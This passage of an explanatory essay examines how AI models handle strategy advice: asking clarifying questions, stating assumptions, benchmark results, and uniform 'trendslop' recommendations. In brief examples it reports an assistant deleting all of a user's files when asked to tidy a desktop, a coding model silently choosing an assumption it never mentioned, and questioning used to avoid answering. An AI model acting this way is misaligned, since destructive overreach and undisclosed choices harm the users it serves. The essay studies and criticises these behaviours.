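which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The value of a question is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after hearing the answer.

Suppose the advisor gives the dental firm a 20% chance of reaching 2,000 practices, which is 0.72 bits of uncertainty. There is a one-in-three chance that the government will soon require digital tax records. If it does, the firm's chance rises to 50% (1 bit), and if not, it falls to 5% (0.29 bits). Learning which will happen would leave an average of 0.52 bits, so it would reduce the uncertainty by about 0.20 bits. Asking whether dentists want good software would not reduce it at all, because everybody already knows the answer.

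*CruxBench* had eight models propose smaller questions for 293 prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. It then measured how far each market's price moved when the answer to a model's question became known. More capable models proposed more informative questions, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline of price movements at random times. This result somewhat understates the models' skill, because traders often anticipate an answer and move the price before it is known.

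Models are also poor at predicting which questions their own conclusions will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a small GPT model forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each. They asked it beforehand which factual questions the forecasts would disagree about, then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the real disagreements. After they grouped questions that meant the same thing, only 13% of the groups contained both predicted and real disagreements. Shuffling the "predicted" and "real" labels at random would have given 39%. For one game, the model expected free throws to matter, but its forecasts disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

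A model that lists "key uncertainties" before doing the work may therefore miss the ones its advice depends on. The remedy is to have it write several complete answers in separate chats and compare their assumptions. In the basketball test, comparing five of the nine forecasts revealed 61% of the disagreements. But Reber and colleagues didn't test open-ended requests, and they counted every disagreement equally, however little it affected the forecast.

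People can supply the outline instead. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that make models work longer on a problem, warns that a model's own breakdown may skip necessary parts or add irrelevant ones. It describes a common compromise in which a person sets the main divisions and the model fills in the detail. For the dental firm, the person might start by separating practices won from practices lost.

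### Teaching founders to state and test hypotheses

The strongest evidence from real businesses comes from four trials that taught founders to work somewhat like scientists. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines the results for 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London, most of them young. The first trial, described separately in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, gave 116 Italian startups ten training sessions each.

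In each trial, the same instructors taught both groups the same business tools, including how to map a business model, interview customers and run experiments. The control group could use the tools as it liked. The other founders had to explain why their business should work, derive hypotheses from that explanation and use the tools to test them. One founder who sold electronics believed customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised in the usual way.

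Research assistants then telephoned the founders about once a month, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere.

| Outcome | Effect of the scientific training |
|---|---|
| Abandoned the project | up 9.8 percentage points |
| Changed the product's main benefit or target customers exactly once | up 8.3 points |
| Made such a change more than twice | down 3.7 points |
| Revenue over the period | up about €7,000 per firm |

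The effect on abandoned projects is the most convincing. About a third of the firms gave up, and the scientifically trained founders did so more often in all four trials, although the difference in the first could have been chance. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit because it saves founders from wasting years on a bad idea. That is plausible, but nobody can know how the abandoned projects would have done, and some may have been good.

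The revenue result is weaker. Most firms earned little or nothing and one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a few successes could account for much of the average. The biggest estimated gain was in London, but it could easily have been due to chance.

For the dental firm, these trials support stating a reason and testing it, which goes further than using trees or tidy lists. The trials also involved weeks of teaching and feedback from experienced instructors, so an AI model that just adds the heading "Hypotheses" to its reply has not given the owner the same help.

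Two newer trials with AI suggest that the effect of a breakdown depends on who uses it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) studied 976 managers who used different kinds of AI for strategic decisions. Experienced managers improved their theories of how a business would create value without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers became more overconfident and complacent, especially with AI systems designed to reason about causes the way the managers did.

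Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, compared AI with training in causal reasoning. According to Bocconi University, where several of the researchers work, the trial involved more than a thousand students. Those who used ChatGPT got higher marks for their work, while the training made students' ideas more varied. An owner could easily assume that a tree is well reasoned because it is well written.

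### Parts that interact

Simon's warning that the parts of a problem interact also applies to the numbers in a tree. Suppose the dental firm advertises heavily and doubles the share of departing practices that consider its software, from 25% to 50%. By the tree's arithmetic, the firm's win rate should double to 20%. But the newly interested practices may be less suited to the software, and if only 20% of them choose it, the win rate rises only to 15%.

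To guard against this, the advisor should put the parts back together before recommending anything. For each proposed action, it should say which other numbers in the tree would change and in which direction. It should also check the actions against each other.

### A tidy tree on the wrong diagnosis

Suppose the advisor assumes that dentists choose their own accounting software and builds a tree of questions about what dentists want. If most dentists use whatever their accountant recommends, the advisor could answer every question correctly and the plan would still fail. Analyzing those questions further won't reveal the mistake.

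The advisor can write down at least two diagnoses and look for an observation that would distinguish between them. Here the owner could telephone ten practices that recently changed supplier and ask who made the decision. If eight say it was the accountant, the firm should be selling to accountants. Ten calls aren't a proper survey, but they are enough to show that a diagnosis is this far wrong.

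### False precision

The firm's figure of 59.6% is less exact than it looks. It assumes that the firm grows by the same number of practices every year. Calculating year by year with a constant win rate gives about 57%. The 12% rate at which practices change supplier is also uncertain. The firm must win about 75% of the practices leaving rivals if the true rate is 9%, and about 51% if it is 15%.

An advisor should vary the least certain number like this and report whether the decision changes. Here it doesn't, because even 51% is five times the firm's present win rate. The advisor can honestly answer "between half and three quarters, compared with a tenth now", which is precise enough to show that the plan needs rethinking. If the range had been 8% to 75%, the owner would need a better figure before deciding.

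### Answering an easier question

An advisor that breaks down a hard question may be tempted to answer only the convenient parts. Asked "How do we get to 2,000 practices?", it may end up giving a good answer to "How do we sell better?" Kahneman calls this *substitution* and argues that people do it without noticing. A founder can do the same with experiments, by testing whether people click on an advertisement because that is easier than finding out whether they will pay.

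The advisor can guard against this by returning to the original question at the end and saying how fully the answer addresses it. For the dental firm, the advisor might say that focusing on practices with new owners could bring the firm to about 1,100 customers in three years if the assumptions hold, but that this is 900 short of the target and nothing in the plan closes the gap. The owner can then accept a smaller target, allow more time, or prepare for a change in the market that may not happen.

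## When to ask for missing facts and when to state an assumption

The calculation that ruled out 2,000 practices in three years relied on a target and two figures that the advisor got from the dental firm's owner. But each question takes some of the owner's time, and an advisor could think of fifty. For any missing fact, the advisor can ask, guess silently, or make a *stated assumption*, a guess it tells the owner about so the owner can correct it.

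### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that the advisor's best guess is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong guess and *q* the cost of asking. The advisor should ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*.

Suppose a business owner's "win" is equally likely to mean market share or profit, and a plan for the wrong one would waste an hour of the owner's time. Guessing would waste 30 minutes on average, so a two-minute question is worth asking. The advisor may also wonder whether to quote prices with or without sales tax. If its guess is only 5% likely to be wrong and a mistake takes five minutes to fix, guessing wastes 15 seconds on average, so the advisor should go ahead without asking.

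If a missing fact couldn't change the advice, a wrong guess about it does no harm, so there is no need to ask. For example, an owner set on supplying 2,000 practices doesn't need to find out exactly how many practices change supplier each year, because the firm would fall far short of that target at any plausible rate.

The rule also works only if the owner's answer removes the chance of a wrong guess. If the answer only lowers that chance from *p* to *p′*, the question saves (*p* − *p′*) × *C* on average. An owner who has never thought about share versus profit might pick one just to be polite. If that answer lowers the chance from 50% to 45%, the question takes two minutes to save an average of three.

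Here is how the advisor might apply the rule to four missing facts, using made-up but reasonable numbers:

| Missing fact | Chance the guess is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected waste | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether winning means share or profit | 50% | 60 min | 30 min | 2 min | Ask |
| How much the firm can spend | 40% | 40 min | 16 min | 2 min | Ask |
| Whether an unusual number of customers leave | 20% | 60 min | 12 min | 30 min (checking the billing records) | State an assumption |
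| Whether to include sales tax | 5% | 5 min | 15 sec | 2 min | Guess |

AI models are usually overconfident, so they will tend to ask too few questions if they apply this rule using their own probability estimates. Suppose a wrong guess would waste an hour and the true chance of one is 20%, but the model estimates 2%. It calculates an expected loss of just over a minute, so it skips a two-minute question that would have saved twelve minutes on average.

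### Assumptions the owner can correct

Stating an assumption reduces the time wasted by a wrong guess. If the plan begins "I'm assuming you want more customers, even if profit stays flat", an owner who wants profit can stop reading and reply. Suppose a wrong guess then wastes five minutes instead of an hour. If the guess is as likely to be wrong as right, the expected waste is 2.5 minutes, hardly more than the time it takes to ask.

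But owners skim. If this one misses the assumption one time in five and loses the full hour each time, the expected waste rises to 8 minutes, and asking the question is clearly worthwhile again. So the assumption should go at the top of the plan, in words that an owner would object to if they were wrong. A phrase like "assuming standard growth objectives" is too vague for anyone to object to.

An unstated assumption can go unnoticed through a lot of careful checking. *The model won't question your premise* (Leth, 2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to build a food journal app that tries to work out which food is causing someone's symptoms. Leth tested the app on invented diaries in which one food made an imaginary person ill, and spent several rounds tuning it on the results. In every round, the food caused illness about half the times the person ate it, a rate the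 model had picked without mentioning it. Anybody with such a severe reaction would notice it without an app, and when Leth switched to a milder one, the earlier results no longer held. This is one developer's anecdote, but a line stating the assumed rate at the start would have prevented the problem.

### OpenAI's guideline

OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, goes through the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* and lists a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Much like the rule above, it tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the user's time. The model should usually attempt the task, state its assumptions and mention what would improve the answer. It should ask first if a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear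 to attempt.

In an example of a serious mistake from the October 2025 version of the Spec, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals. A "guideline" is the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and context alone can override it. So if the dental firm's owner writes "I'm seeing the bank in ten minutes, give me your best guess", the model should skip the questions.

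OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It builds its guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the new advice on ambiguous requests as being that the model should cover all the likely meanings if it can and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

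Answering every possible meaning of a question works well when there are only two. The advisor can write one short plan for market share and another for profit, and the owner can pick. But four possible goals, three budgets and two kinds of market would need 24 plans, so the advisor still has to ask something for most open-ended strategic questions.

The new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and an advisor comes close to doing that when it assumes what "win" means without saying so.

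Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that another new part of the rulebook covers the use of past chats and memories. An advisor should not ask for a number that the owner gave it last week, but it may need to ask again about a budget from last year. The rulebook describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company admits that they don't fully behave this way yet.

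### Consulting interviews with hidden facts

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) tests whether models can draw out the facts they need. Its 423 practice cases come from casebooks that business students use to prepare for consulting job interviews. The tested model plays the candidate and sees only the opening problem. A second model plays the interviewer and has the rest of the case, such as the market's size and the client's costs.

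The interviewer reveals facts one at a time, and only when the candidate asks about that subject. If the case doesn't contain the fact the candidate asks for, the interviewer tells the candidate to make a reasonable assumption or try another approach. The interview lasts at most 12 rounds and should end with a recommendation.

A third model then reads the transcript and the whole case, including the casebook's solution. It scores the candidate from 0 to 10 on structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. Its instructions describe 5 to 6 as an average candidate and 8 as consultant level. These are the overall scores for nine ways of running four models:

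| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its own instructions after earlier cases (GEPA) | 8.28 | 7.89 | 8.10 | 7.57 |
| Keeps a cheatsheet from earlier cases (DC) | 8.00 | 8.08 | – | – |
| Builds a playbook from earlier successes (ACE) | 7.63 | 7.49 | – | – |
| Looks up its reasoning on earlier cases (AMEM) | 7.37 | 7.66 | 7.58 | 7.68 |
| Reasons step by step (CoT) | 7.12 | 7.15 | 7.06 | 7.20 |
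| Several copies discuss the case (Discussion) | 6.80 | 6.68 | 6.74 | 6.89 |
| Reflects on its failures and tries again (Reflexion) | 6.75 | 6.61 | 6.63 | 6.41 |
| Several copies argue (Debate) | 6.45 | 6.75 | 6.29 | 6.81 |
| Criticises and revises its answers (Self-Refine) | 6.38 | 6.47 | 6.33 | 6.46 |

With every model, the methods that carry lessons over from earlier cases did better than plain step-by-step reasoning, and the methods that only add discussion or self-criticism did worse. Perhaps the model learns from similar cases which questions to ask. It might also learn what this particular judge likes, and the test can't separate the two effects.

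Some of the methods also used far more computing than others. On a sample of 50 tasks, GEPA used about 45 times as much text per task as step-by-step reasoning. But looking up earlier cases used no more text than step-by-step reasoning and raised the consulting score by a quarter to half a point. A firm that sells AI advice could therefore try recording which questions changed its advice to earlier clients.

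EnterpriseBench also includes ordinary finance and business questions that give the model all the facts from the start. Doing well on these did not reliably mean doing well in the interviews. With DeepSeek-V3, self-criticism raised the share of correct answers on complex reasoning questions from 58% to 73%, but gave the lowest consulting score of any method. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 33 of these questions, so some of that gain could be luck. With step-by-step reasoning, the four models answered between 58% and 76% of the complex reasoning questions correctly, but their consulting scores differed by at most 0.14 points.

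The results were even less stable in a simulation where the model orders stock for a shop and deliveries arrive late. Discussion among several copies of the model led to the lowest costs of any method with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1.

### How far to trust the model judge

To check the judge, Yang and colleagues had three people score each of 500 transcripts. The judge's overall scores correlated at 0.89 with the people's average. The two were within a point 85% of the time, but only 67% on quantitative reasoning. In a smaller check on 20 cases, people gave lower scores than the judge, especially for quantitative reasoning and communication.

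A one-point error is large when most methods are less than a point apart. Averaging over hundreds of cases removes random errors, but not a consistent preference for, say, tidy and confident answers. The human scorers may share that preference. They also had the same casebook, and nobody could check whether a recommendation would have worked for a real client.

The four scores don't show how many of the hidden facts each model found, either. A model with a low score may have asked bad questions, or asked good ones and used the answers poorly. No people took the interviews as candidates, so we can't say whether a score of 7 or 8 is better than a business student would get. None of the four models is among the leading ones of late 2026.

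The interviewer is also much more helpful than most clients. It has every fact in the case, answers at once, and gives a hint if the candidate gets stuck.

### Training models to ask better questions

Choosing the right question seems to be a separate skill from solving the problem. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked a single fact and had them choose which question to ask. The leading models of the time did very well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

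These cases were easy in one respect, since exactly one fact was missing and the models chose from a list. A request like "Tell us how to win the market" leaves out nearly every fact the model needs. The model may also fail to detect that the request is unclear. In the robot tests described earlier, models hardly ever held back when an instruction was ambiguous.

One likely reason is that developers often train models on ratings of single replies. A rater who sees only one reply will usually prefer an answer over a clarifying question, because the question's benefit comes later in the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by simulating how the conversation would continue after each possible reply and rewarding the replies that lead to good results.

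On tasks such as writing documents and code, their models scored 18.5% higher on average than the comparison models, and a model judge rated them 46.3% more interactive. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%. The time saving matters most here because it suggests that the questions saved more time than they took. But an owner can't judge a strategy immediately, as those people could judge a finished document, so the same training might teach a model to ask questions that make owners feel understood, whether or not the answers improve the plan.

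### Losses in long conversations

Another drawback of asking questions is that it spreads the facts over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as coding and mathematics into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell by 39%.

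The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models tended to guess at the missing details, produce a full answer too early and then stick to it even after new facts arrived. Performance recovered almost completely when the researchers put all the pieces into one message, so most of the loss came from getting the facts one by one rather than from splitting them up.

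This complicates the advice to give a provisional answer, because the models stuck to their early answers. The advisor can reduce the risk by keeping the provisional answer short and asking its questions together instead of one per message. Once the owner has replied, it helps to put the original request and all the facts into a single message in a new chat. The models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have less of this problem, but starting a new chat takes the owner only a minute.

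### When questions replace the answer

Asking questions is an easy way to avoid answering, because a reply made up only of questions can't be wrong. An owner who asks how to win the market and gets back only twelve questions has received a polite but useless refusal. EnterpriseBench's interviewer handles this well. If a candidate keeps asking for data without analysing any, the interviewer has it summarise what it knows and propose a structure or hypothesis before giving it more data.

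An owner can do the same by asking, "What would you recommend if I couldn't answer any of these?" Before sending each question, the advisor can also write down what it would recommend after each likely answer. If the recommendations are the same, it should drop the question.

An AI model that acts for the owner has to be more careful than one that only gives advice. Suppose it is about to send the trial letters that offer 300 practices a 20% discount. If it mistakenly uses the list of existing customers, who already pay full price, the firm could lose $120,000 a year in profit. Even a 1% chance of that mistake is an expected loss of $1,200 a year, so the model should ask which list to use, even though it almost certainly has the right one.

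### When the owner doesn't know either

The other common objection to asking is that owners often can't answer. If the owner would have to look a figure up, the advisor can assume one and say what actual figure would change the plan. Asking is pointless if nobody could know the answer.

The goal is harder to ask about because the owner may not have decided on one. "What are your strategic objectives?" will probably get a vague answer. A choice between concrete outcomes is easier to answer, such as "Would you rather have 1,200 customers and the same profit as now, or 500 customers and 25% more profit?" With the prices and costs used earlier, the firm would get the first outcome if a 20% price cut doubled its customers, and the second if a 20% price rise lost it 100 customers.

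Some owners will need more help than one question gives, as many did in the Mexican consulting trial. When an owner is undecided, the advisor should therefore start with steps that make sense under either goal.

### A provisional answer with two questions

The advisor's first reply to "Tell us how to win the market" could look like this:

> Before you cut prices or spend more on advertising, I'd find out why practices choose you or turn you down. You could phone ten that signed up recently and ten that looked at your software and said no. If most of the second group were put off by the work of moving their records, you could offer to do it for them and see whether more sign up. I'm assuming that you want more customers without losing money, that you can afford one or two more salespeople, and that about one customer in eight leaves each year. If your billing records show more than one in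 five leaving, I'd work on keeping customers first. Your answers to two questions could also change this plan. Would you rather double your customers or your profit? For profit, I'd look at raising your prices before trying to grow. How much could you spend over the next two years? If you could afford to buy a small rival, that may be faster than hiring salespeople. If you aren't sure about either answer, I'd still make the phone calls, because they're useful whichever way you decide.

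The owner can act on this reply the same day without answering either question. Each question comes with an explanation of how the answer would change the advice, so the owner can see why it matters. The assumption about customers leaving includes the rate at which departures would start to matter, so the owner doesn't have to work out the business's exact rate.

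## Why AI strategy advice comes out generic

The sample reply to the dental firm's owner starts with phone calls because nobody yet knows why practices turn the software down. A model could instead tell the owner to stand out from competitors, invest for the long term and use technology to support the staff. That advice isn't obviously wrong, but it would apply equally well to an unrelated business, such as a bakery.

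### Seven forced choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, call such advice "trendslop", meaning fashionable ideas that a model recommends whatever the firm's situation. The three business-school researchers had seven AI models choose between opposed strategies on seven questions:

| Question | The two options |
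|---|---|
| Where should the money go? | New markets (exploration) or the existing business (exploitation) |
| Who should decide? | Headquarters or local units |
| Which results matter more? | This quarter's or those several years away |
| How should the firm treat rivals? | Compete or collaborate |
| What kind of innovation? | Radical or incremental |
| What should it sell? | Something distinctive at a higher price (differentiation) or something standard at low cost (commoditisation) |
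| What is technology for? | Replacing workers (automation) or helping them (augmentation) |

Each of the seven models answered each question 50 times. On most questions, nearly all the models leaned the same way, and they favoured differentiation, augmentation and the long term especially often. Only the choice between exploration and exploitation really divided them. Two of the seven, ChatGPT and GPT-5 accessed directly, come from the same developer, so the agreement is among six developers' products.

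The researchers then tried to change the answers of one model, GPT-5 in ChatGPT. In over 15,000 trials they varied the prompt, for example by reversing the order of the options, telling the model it was the manager, asking for pros and cons, or promising a reward. In over 15,000 more they varied the context, from naming an industry to describing a particular company in detail. (Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, gives the impression that all seven models went through the 15,000 simulations.)

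| What changed | Effect on the share of answers that followed the model's usual preference |
|---|---|
| The prompt, for differentiation and augmentation | Fell by less than 2% |
| The prompt, for the other five questions | Moved by about 22%, sometimes up and sometimes down |
| Only the order of the options, for those five | Fell by 19% |
| The context | Moved by 11% on average, sometimes up and sometimes down |

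Detailed descriptions weakened the preferences, but the model still leaned the same way.

### Uniform advice can be a fair default

An advisor that has to pick one option should always pick the one more likely to be right. Suppose differentiation is right for 60% of firms, low cost is right for the rest, and the advisor knows nothing about the firm asking. If it always recommends differentiation, it will be right 60% of the time, but if it recommends differentiation 60% of the time and low cost 40% of the time, it will be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Fifty identical answers may therefore reflect a very slight preference. According to Romasanta and colleagues, neutral models would have scored near the middle on each question, but such a score would be a sign of guessing.

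The study also can't show that the popular answers were bad, because the questions had no known right answer and nobody measured how a firm did after following the advice. *Ingest*, an online commentary on the article, makes this objection and adds that the article omits the exact prompts, statistical tests and model versions needed to check the results. The researchers cite Walmart and Costco as evidence that low cost can beat differentiation. It can, but both companies keep their prices down in large part because they are enormous. For a firm with 600 of 10,000 practices, differentiation is a reasonable place to start.

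The small effect of context is also hard to interpret, though it looks worse for the model. An average shift of 11% would be poor if half the companies described needed the unfashionable option, but sensible if hardly any did. A better test would use pairs of companies that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether they can produce at half their rivals' cost, and count how often the advice differs.

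One small replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, suggests that context can matter a great deal. It reports 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of these choices. When the prompt described a specific organisation, GPT-4o reversed its recommendation entirely, and 98% of its answers were direct, up from 72%. But the runs were split across three kinds of prompt, leaving only about ten for each combination of model, choice and prompt. GPT-4o is also older than the model in the original trials, so the difference in results could come from the model, the descriptions or chance.

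The effect of option order is the clearest error in the study, since the merits of two strategies don't depend on which one the owner types first. Older models had the same fault. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), GPT-4 chose whichever of two products came first about 75% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 83% of the time. GPT-5's two strongest preferences hardly changed when the options were reordered, so order probably matters most when a model has no strong view. In those cases, an owner who asks once gets a firm recommendation without knowing that a different order could have reversed it, though this may do little harm if the options are about equally good.

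### Recommending both at once

When the researchers didn't force ChatGPT to choose between two options, it often recommended both, such as differentiation and low cost. They call this the "hybrid trap". Strategy scholars have long warned that a firm that pursues both differentiation and low cost can end up "stuck in the middle", because the two require different abilities.

The dental firm's accounts show how this can go wrong. It now charges each practice $2,000 and earns $800 of that, for a total of $480,000 a year. Suppose it could offer a cheap version with online guides instead of telephone support, or an expensive one with round-the-clock support and free help moving records.

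| | Cheap and simple | Expensive, with more help | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,500 | $2,400 | $1,500 |
| Cost of serving a practice | $700 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Left over per practice | $800 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Customers needed to earn $480,000 | 600 | 480 | 4,800 |

Giving everybody the better service at the lower price would mean signing up nearly half the country just to stand still.

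But Romasanta and colleagues go too far when they advise treating every hybrid as a red flag. The firm could sell the two versions side by side, and if 300 practices took each, it would earn $540,000. This works only if the practices on the cheap version stop telephoning. So an advisor that recommends both should say which customers get what and work out the cost, and if it can't, it has probably just avoided the choice.

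Some of the seven choices also aren't either-or decisions. Most established firms spend on both their existing business and new ones, and the useful question is how much to spend on each.

### What models do with a budget

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching, and compared their results with past results from 249 MBA students. The player runs a company that gets about 80% of its revenue from an established battery technology and 20% from a new one, and divides its research budget between them over eight periods. The score combines total profit, total revenue and how much the new technology earns at the end.

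Several models from around early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average. They timed their investments and prices well enough to get both strong profits and growth, so doing both was the winning strategy in this case. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, released later in 2025, scored below the students, partly because they invested too much in the established technology.

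This is nearly the opposite of trendslop. GPT-5 favoured the long term when asked to choose, but neglected the future when it had a budget to spend. The two tests differ in many ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that the model contradicts itself, but it does give the owner a reason to check how a plan spends money as well as what it says. A plan that says "invest for the long term" but puts 95% of the money into this year's sales campaign is a short-term plan.

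Low scores in the simulation don't necessarily mean bad advice, either. The late-2025 models made high total profits, and an owner who plans to retire in five years might prefer those profits to growth in a new technology. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the direction of the bias may have changed again.

### Where the preferences might come from

Romasanta and colleagues blame popular business writing. The internet has far more articles about finding a unique selling point than about running an efficient supply chain, so a model trained to predict text will tend to repeat the first kind. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper in *Strategy Science*, argues more generally that language models favour ideas common in their training data and rarely produce unusual ones. The explanation is plausible, but neither work tested whether business articles cause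 the strategy preferences. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of business writing and then ask them the seven questions.

Another possible cause is the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, when developers reward replies that people approve of. Raters may prefer advice that sounds humane and far-sighted. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested the effect of this later training as a whole by comparing versions of a small Llama model from before and after it. Each of 20 dilemmas offered a cautious or ethical option and one that served the business. In one dilemma, a food company finds that contamination is rising but still legal, and has to decide whether to halt production.

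The earlier version favoured the cautious option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and the later version in 19. Park then added pressure towards the business option, such as a threat of bankruptcy. Where the models had first favoured caution, the earlier version switched to the business option in 67% of cases and the later one in 9%. GPT-5 mini switched in 25% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in under 2%.

Much of the gap between the Llama versions comes from where they started. Pressure cut average support for caution from 58% to 43% in the earlier version and from 92% to 82% in the later one. The drops are fairly similar, but only the first took support below half. So the later training mainly gave the model a strong default that ordinary pressure was too weak to overturn. It also changed whose interests the model put first. When asked to rank the people affected by a business decision, the earlier version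 put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. For the later version, the figures were 28% and 42%.

This is good evidence that later training can produce uniform advice. It doesn't show that later training produced trendslop, because Park's dilemmas were about matters such as safety, honesty and privacy, where developers deliberately train models to be careful. The comparison also can't separate the effect of approval ratings from the effect of other training at that stage.

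The names of the options might matter too. "Augmentation" and "collaboration" sound nicer than "automation" and "commoditisation". *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested whether pleasant words sway models. Three models played a game in which they repeatedly chose one of three options and saw the reward. In some runs, the worst option had a pleasant name such as "phenomenal" and the best had an unpleasant one such as "repulsive". The figures below show how much reward each model missed, from 0% if it always chose the best option to 100% if it always chose the worst. The ranges cover three versions of the game.

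| Model | Meaningless names | Misleading pleasant and unpleasant names |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 29–47% | 51–90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15–16% | 29–34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15% | 15% |

The names badly misled one model, somewhat misled another and had no visible effect on the third, though there were only ten runs of each kind. The two affected models were misled even though they had rewards to correct them, which a model giving strategy advice does not have.

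Nobody seems to have tried this test on the seven questions by rewording the options. The trendslop article describes the low-cost strategy as accepting "price-taker status", which sounds unappealing. If the models were given similar wording, they may have been rejecting the description rather than the strategy. They might choose the same strategy more often if it were worded as "Sell a reliable product for less than anyone else can".

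### When rivals get the same advice

Even when stock advice suits the firm, rivals that ask similar models the same question may end up with the same plan. *Mean Articulation Machines* quotes the strategy scholar Jay Barney on the value of a strategy that no current or potential competitor is also using.

For example, the dental firm could focus on practices with new owners. On the figures used earlier, about 376 practices a year leave a rival after a sale (12% of 9,400, divided by three). If only the dental firm pursues them and it wins half, it gains 188. If three rivals do the same and the four suppliers share these practices equally, it gains 94 and still has to pay for moving their records.

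Other advice keeps more of its value when competitors follow it too. Checking why customers leave is useful whatever competitors do, as was servicing looms before they broke down, a practice from the Indian textile trial. "Differentiate" is also too vague to lead competitors to the same strategy by itself, since one supplier could specialise in insurance claims and another in large dental chains. The problem gets serious when models recommend the same specific move.

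Researchers disagree about how similar models' answers are. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), found that a model repeats itself on open-ended requests and that different models give strikingly similar answers. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the data and found that part of the similarity came from the measure, which counted between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas as near-duplicates because they responded to the same request. Such a measure could count two plans for selling dental software as near-duplicates even if one raises the price and the other cuts it.

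Models may also be bad at being different on purpose. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players diverged when the game rewarded it, but language models kept making similar choices. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that many decision makers can end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is better than what each used before, because they all make the same mistakes.

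*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), however, argues that competitors will inevitably get at least slightly different advice because they phrase their questions differently. In the mathematical model in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, every firm in an industry hands its strategy to an AI, and profits can still stay high because firms have good reasons not to imitate each other. But the firms eventually stop trying new business models and may never find better ones. The AIs in this model also learn from their own firm's results year after year, unlike a chatbot answering a single question.

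The dental firm's best protection is probably its own information. Its rivals can also ask a model how to sell to dentists, but they don't know why the firm's last fifty customers signed up. The advisor can also check whether each recommendation would still work if the firm's largest rival received it the same day.

### Remedies and their evidence

Swapping the order of the options has the best support. The owner asks the same question in two new chats, with the options reversed in the second. If the recommendation changes, the order decided it, and the owner should treat the choice as open. With more than two options, the owner can shuffle them several times and count the results. However, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that shuffling reduced order bias in a card game without removing it. Combining many answers generally helps. Allen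 and McDonald describe research by Doshi and colleagues in which single model judgements of business plans were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings resembled those of human experts. But combining can't remove a preference that appears in every answer, and GPT-5's preference for differentiation appeared in nearly all of them.

For preferences like that, Romasanta and colleagues suggest telling the model to make the strongest possible case for the unfashionable option, but models don't always comply. In the small replication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to do so in 75% of runs and GPT-4o in 27.5%. Claude kept recommending collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive competition. An owner who tries this should check that the reply argues the other side fully, because a weak case could make the original advice look stronger than it is.

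A general warning is less reliable. Austin and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that the options' names might be misleading. The warning usually helped when the names were misleading and usually did harm when they were accurate. Telling a model to avoid fashionable advice could similarly steer it away from a fashionable idea that is right.

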